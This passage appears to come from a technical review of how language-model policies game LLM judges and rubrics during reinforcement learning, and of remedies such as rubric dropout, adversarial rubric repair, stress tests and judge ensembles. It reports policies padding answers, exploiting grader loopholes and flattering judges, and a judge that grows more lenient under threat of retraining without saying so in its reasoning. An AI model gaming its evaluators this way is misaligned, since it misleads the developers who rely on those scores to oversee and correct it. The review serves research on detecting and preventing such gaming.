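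Zhou's setup made gaming worse than usual because the model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a less accurate model has more room to game the grader. When the model could reason before answering, it got about 84% of problems right and the gap was only 9 percentage points.

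The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the submitted one if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should have been at most about 7%. The 72% rate shows that the judge was relying on the submitted answer when it was told to recompute.

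Writing a solution before judging helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a coding test, Zhou had judges pick from 16 programs for each task and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Writing a solution first cut this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

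Maths answers are also easier to check, because they either match a reference answer or don't. For its difficult questions, Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, and Liu and colleagues' second policy still won 86% of those comparisons. On an open-ended question, a judge can write a good answer and still be persuaded that a very different response is better.

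A judge's written reasoning may omit what influenced its verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three judges on responses to safety prompts, varying what the judge read about the consequences of its verdict, such as retraining or decommissioning. All three became more lenient, by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. One was a reasoning model, and its written reasoning did not mention the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements.

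### Gains confirmed by people or answer keys

Some studies have found real gains from judges that write out their reasoning before they score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Writing-Zero*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model for Chinese writing. For each pair of responses, the model writes principles and a critique, then scores both. They compared it with a conventional reward model that outputs one number.

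The conventional model was more accurate than the critique-writing model on fixed tests, scoring 64.7% against 57.5% on cultural and creative writing. But a policy trained against the conventional model from an untuned base model padded its responses with explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations averaged 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the policy trained against the critique-writing model. Some of the first policy's output became unreadable, yet the policy scored higher on a public writing benchmark, 8.87 against 8.29. A separate reward model that tracked human ratings ranked the second policy higher.

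Human raters compared a second pair of policies, which started from a model already tuned for writing. They preferred the policy trained with critiques in 28 of 166 cases and the conventional one in 18, and saw no difference in 120. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The raters more clearly preferred the critique-trained policy to its starting point, by 47 to 13, so training against the critiques improved the writing. Jia and colleagues also trained the two policies with different algorithms, so it is less certain how much of the advantage over the conventional one came from the critiques.

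Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar judge for stories, partly on professional screenwriters' choices. *Rewarding Creativity* reports that a policy trained against the judge wrote better stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge agreed with people's preferences only 68% of the time, so a policy trained for longer would have plenty of errors to exploit.

The evidence is firmer when the grader has an answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A simple program compared each answer with the key, but it rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form. Adding a small reasoning model to recheck the rejected answers raised the policy's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. The reasoning model had a much narrower job than judging an essay, because the program had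 already handled the easy cases and the model was given the correct answer.

Even so, a more accurate version of the same reasoning model did worse. Huang and colleagues trained the model further to recognise correct answers, and it improved on fixed tests. But after about 450 steps, the policy found worthless answers that the grader accepted, and real accuracy collapsed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) repeated this comparison and found that, on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate version in all three runs and the original in one.

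A judge that gave its verdict without written reasoning held up throughout training, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a stronger model. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy something extra to manipulate. The gold-standard scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggested the opposite. The two kinds of judge had different jobs, since the direct judge in the maths experiment only had to decide whether two answers matched.

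The order of reasoning and verdict may matter too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific rubrics with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Judges that wrote the critique afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, and those that wrote it first did so in 3. They suspect that when a weak judge writes the critique first, its reasoning can lead it to the wrong verdict. Many of the differences were small, and the finished policies were scored by GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge that Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled.

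## Evaluator designs meant to shrink gaming

A developer who cannot find a judge that withstands training can still use an imperfect one differently. In Nairobi, the gaming-aware rules gave less weight to behaviours that people found easy to fake. This requires measuring how hard each behaviour is to fake. Developers of language models rarely have such measurements, so most methods for reducing gaming during training work in other ways.

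### Scoring a random part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, a trick that works once can earn the same reward at every training step. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each step. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

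Dropout leaves each criterion's relative weight unchanged when averaged over many steps, so the earlier formula w²/c would predict no change in gaming. The paper suggests that dropout instead makes some rewards less steady. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. The paper offers this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

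The test used policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded answers to new prompts every 20 steps. Without dropout, its score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table gives averages for the largest policies over steps 400 to 600.

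| Subject | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Criteria only the training judge credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 37.3% |
| Science | 50% | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 29.5% |

These measures cover every criterion and not just one patched feature, so total gaming fell, at least according to the stronger judge's scores. But most of it remained. With 50% dropout, the science policy ended 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The medical gain may also be due to chance, since two runs of a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without it.

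Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric about an elbow injury in small children had three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after age 5. If each has an even chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only one time in eight. "Block dropout" removes similar criteria as a group, and it raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size.

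The paper also tried giving more weight to criteria on which a policy's responses differed most. With this weighting, the stronger judge's medical score averaged 27.0%, lower than with no remedy. This fits the earlier model, in which concentrating weight leads to more gaming.

### Drawing test tasks at random

Truong and colleagues propose a similar method for benchmarks, to stop developers from neglecting whatever a published test leaves out. The evaluator keeps its pool of tasks private and draws one at random. A developer who doesn't know the pool does best by preparing for everything that might be in it, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The method therefore works best when developers overestimate what the evaluator knows, and a developer who can guess which tasks the evaluator has missed can still neglect them.

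A score based on one task is very noisy, but each extra task gives developers more information about the pool. If the evaluator reveals k tasks a round and N tasks matter to society, the proven limit on society's loss after t rounds is proportional to

kt/(kt + N).

With N = 400, this fraction after 20 rounds is about 5% if the evaluator reveals one task per round and about 62% if it reveals 32. Averaging 32 tasks from a large pool would reduce the noise in each score by a factor of about 5.7.

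The evaluator can offset the leaks by adding tasks from areas it has missed, for instance after users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks and eight skills, starting with an evaluator whose tasks covered only four of the skills. The loss kept growing when the evaluator added no new areas, but peaked and then declined when it did. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

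The simulation counts performance on all the tasks that matter, so it measures the total loss. It shows that random tests can reduce neglect, but it doesn't show that they reduce faking, because it assumes that every gain on a tested task is real.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts and adds them, which dropping criteria at random does not do. One LLM agent writes a response that meets every criterion but is bad in some way. If the grader gives it full marks and a second agent confirms the defect, a third agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

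In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a repair adds another criterion to the rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave that response the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses.

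This is accuracy on fixed responses, which is a weak guide to what happens in training (see earlier sections). Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on the rubrics, and their own rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The lead held after adjustments for length and style, which they call "indirect evidence" of less gaming. But the judge was GPT-4.1, one of the judges that a policy fooled in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The attacker and the agent that confirms defects also run on the same model, so any defect that this model cannot recognise will stay in the rubric.

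*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test for rubrics written by LLMs. Each of its 169 tasks supplies documents and demands a conclusion they cannot support, which an honest answer must acknowledge. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer to score well on it. The attack succeeds if the answer scores at least as high as an honest one while violating a list of what the documents allow.

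One task is to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, they succeeded on 36% to 98%, but on none when the rubrics followed the list of permitted claims. Better criteria can therefore stop these attacks, at least when the rubric's author already knows the right answer. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. It cut the success rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third,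 and the first two drops could easily be chance.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, Claude Opus 5 counted 15 successful attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol counted 34. Comparing rubrics before and after a repair therefore requires the same checker, and the absolute numbers call for caution.

Developers can attack a judge before training, just as they can a rubric. Lyu and colleagues give the judge worthless answers, including gibberish, under the exact settings that training will use, and count how many it accepts. This audit can catch only the tricks that someone has thought to submit.

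### Adding criteria during training

Some tricks appear only after training begins, such as telling the grader that "the following advice is the most relevant". *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a way to add criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, an LLM compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. One new criterion was that responses should avoid "over-enumeration".

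The justification for the method assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria. The error in each training update is then at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria that the rubric omits, so adding those criteria lowers the limit. But if a trick also fools the LLM that writes the criteria, the LLM would not treat it as a fault and could even make it a new criterion.

On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the win rate was 30.0% before training, 46.4% after training on fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% after training with added criteria. Corrected for length, the rates were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. So most of the apparent improvement depended on longer answers, with or without the added criteria.

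Results improved slightly on questions with known answers. After separate training on expert rubrics, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 34.7% to 36.2% without added criteria and to 38.1% with them. The paper did not measure gaming directly, so it shows that the policy got somewhat better but not that total gaming fell.

### Changing the surface and scoring again

The Evaluator Stress Test tries to detect gaming instead of preventing it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each response in two ways. Five versions change the format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. Five others change the content by paraphrasing it or extracting the key points, while keeping the format. The test then calculates

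G = format effect/(format effect + content effect),

where each effect is the average fall in the judge's score. (This G is unrelated to the earlier gap.) If changing the format costs a response 0.3 points and changing the content costs it 0.1, G is 0.75. A value above 0.6 triggers a warning.

Human raters labelled 1,200 cases from four kinds of language-model task. The detector, which combines this test with two others, was right in about three in four of its warnings (74.2% precision) and caught nearly four in five gamed responses (78.6% recall). In runs with ten checkpoints, warnings typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

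The stress test detects only gaming that depends on format. In a separate trial with confident false claims, flattery and invented citations, it caught 11% to 18% of cases. A policy that stopped using bullet points and started inventing citations would therefore appear to have stopped gaming. Another detector, which tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human preferences, caught 67% to 71% of these cases. The self-internalisation gap is another warning sign that doesn't depend on format, but it cannot detect a faulty rubric.

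Akter and colleagues also used the warnings to change training by cutting the scores of flagged responses by 20%, switching judges or filtering the data. People then preferred the policy's answers in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%. This is better evidence than a fall in formatting tricks, because human raters could also mark down whatever replaced those tricks.

### Combining judges

If judges make different mistakes, a response that fools one may not fool the average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

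v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ².

Optimisation makes the error that remains after averaging judges' scores matter more. When a policy writes K candidates and the judges pick the best, they overstate its quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v is the variance of their average error, excluding errors that affect all answers to the prompt equally. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, replacing one judge with infinitely many halves v, but going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log K and returns the bound to its original value.

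Real judges seem to be about that similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones.

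The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, and cleverer ways of combining the panel's votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. Many items were ambiguous even to people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings, but training against the panel could still reward a policy for finding cases that all nine get wrong.

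A policy could fool its training judge and the reference judge together, and agreement between them would not reveal it. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, they may be right, or they may all be overrating a response that deserves a 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing calculated from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether AI agents take them. In 93.6% of runs, its two judges agreed on whether the agent had cheated. In a sample of 23 mostly difficult cases, their shared verdict matched a person's in only 18.

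### Anchoring scores to results

A checkable result can expose an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab tested their ensembles on school maths problems and measured quality by the exact answer. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the judges picked one. Five judges overstated the quality of their choice less than single judges did, and on average picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often. Checking against the answer key counts every wrong choice, whichever feature misled the judges, so this is a fall in total gaming. But the five judges picked a correct solution for only 10% of the test problems, although 37% had at least one correct solution to choose from.

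Few tasks have an answer key. Afrin and Shihab also tried using two reward models as references instead. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of reference could decide whether a remedy seems to help on open-ended work.

Checks can also be wrong or too narrow. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark of programming tasks on which models can cheat. On the clear problems, GPT-5 as a judge made one false accusation and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of, but many judges missed cheating on a problem with an incorrect test case. An answer key also doesn't test how a model reached its answer, so Akter and colleagues include a detector for runs in which answers improve while the reasoning gets worse.

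### Costs and false alarms

The table compares what each remedy adds to the work and what it may lose.

| Remedy | Extra work | Main loss or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout | No extra judging | Dropping 60% of criteria did slightly worse than dropping none |
| Random private tests | New tasks as old ones leak | Noisier scores that outsiders cannot easily audit |
| Rubric repair | Several rounds of model calls per rubric, once | A mistaken quality judge can add bad criteria |
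| Criteria added in training | Eight comparisons per prompt at each step | The standard changes during training |
| Stress test | About 2% more computing, plus some human checks | False alarms, and tricks that don't depend on format |
| Five judges | About five times as much judging | Shared errors remain |
| Outcome checks | Little, where an answer key exists | Qualities that no program can check |

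Adding judges to a panel soon brings little benefit. In Kohli's nine-judge panel, five judges supplied about 2.0 of the 2.2 effective votes, and the other four added only about 0.2.

False alarms matter most when gaming is rare. The stress test wrongly flags about 6.2% of honest responses. If 170 of 1,000 responses are gamed, roughly the rate in Akter and colleagues' data, the test catches about 134 of them and wrongly flags about 51 honest ones. If only 10 are gamed, as might happen when a policy has just started gaming the evaluator, the test catches about 8 and wrongly flags about 61, so a developer who penalised every flagged response would mostly be penalising honest ones.

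A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' thresholds so that about 5% of honest responses trigger a warning. If a trick is rare, most warnings would then be false alarms. Early in training, it may be safer to have a person read the flagged responses and to change the reward only after that person confirms the trick.
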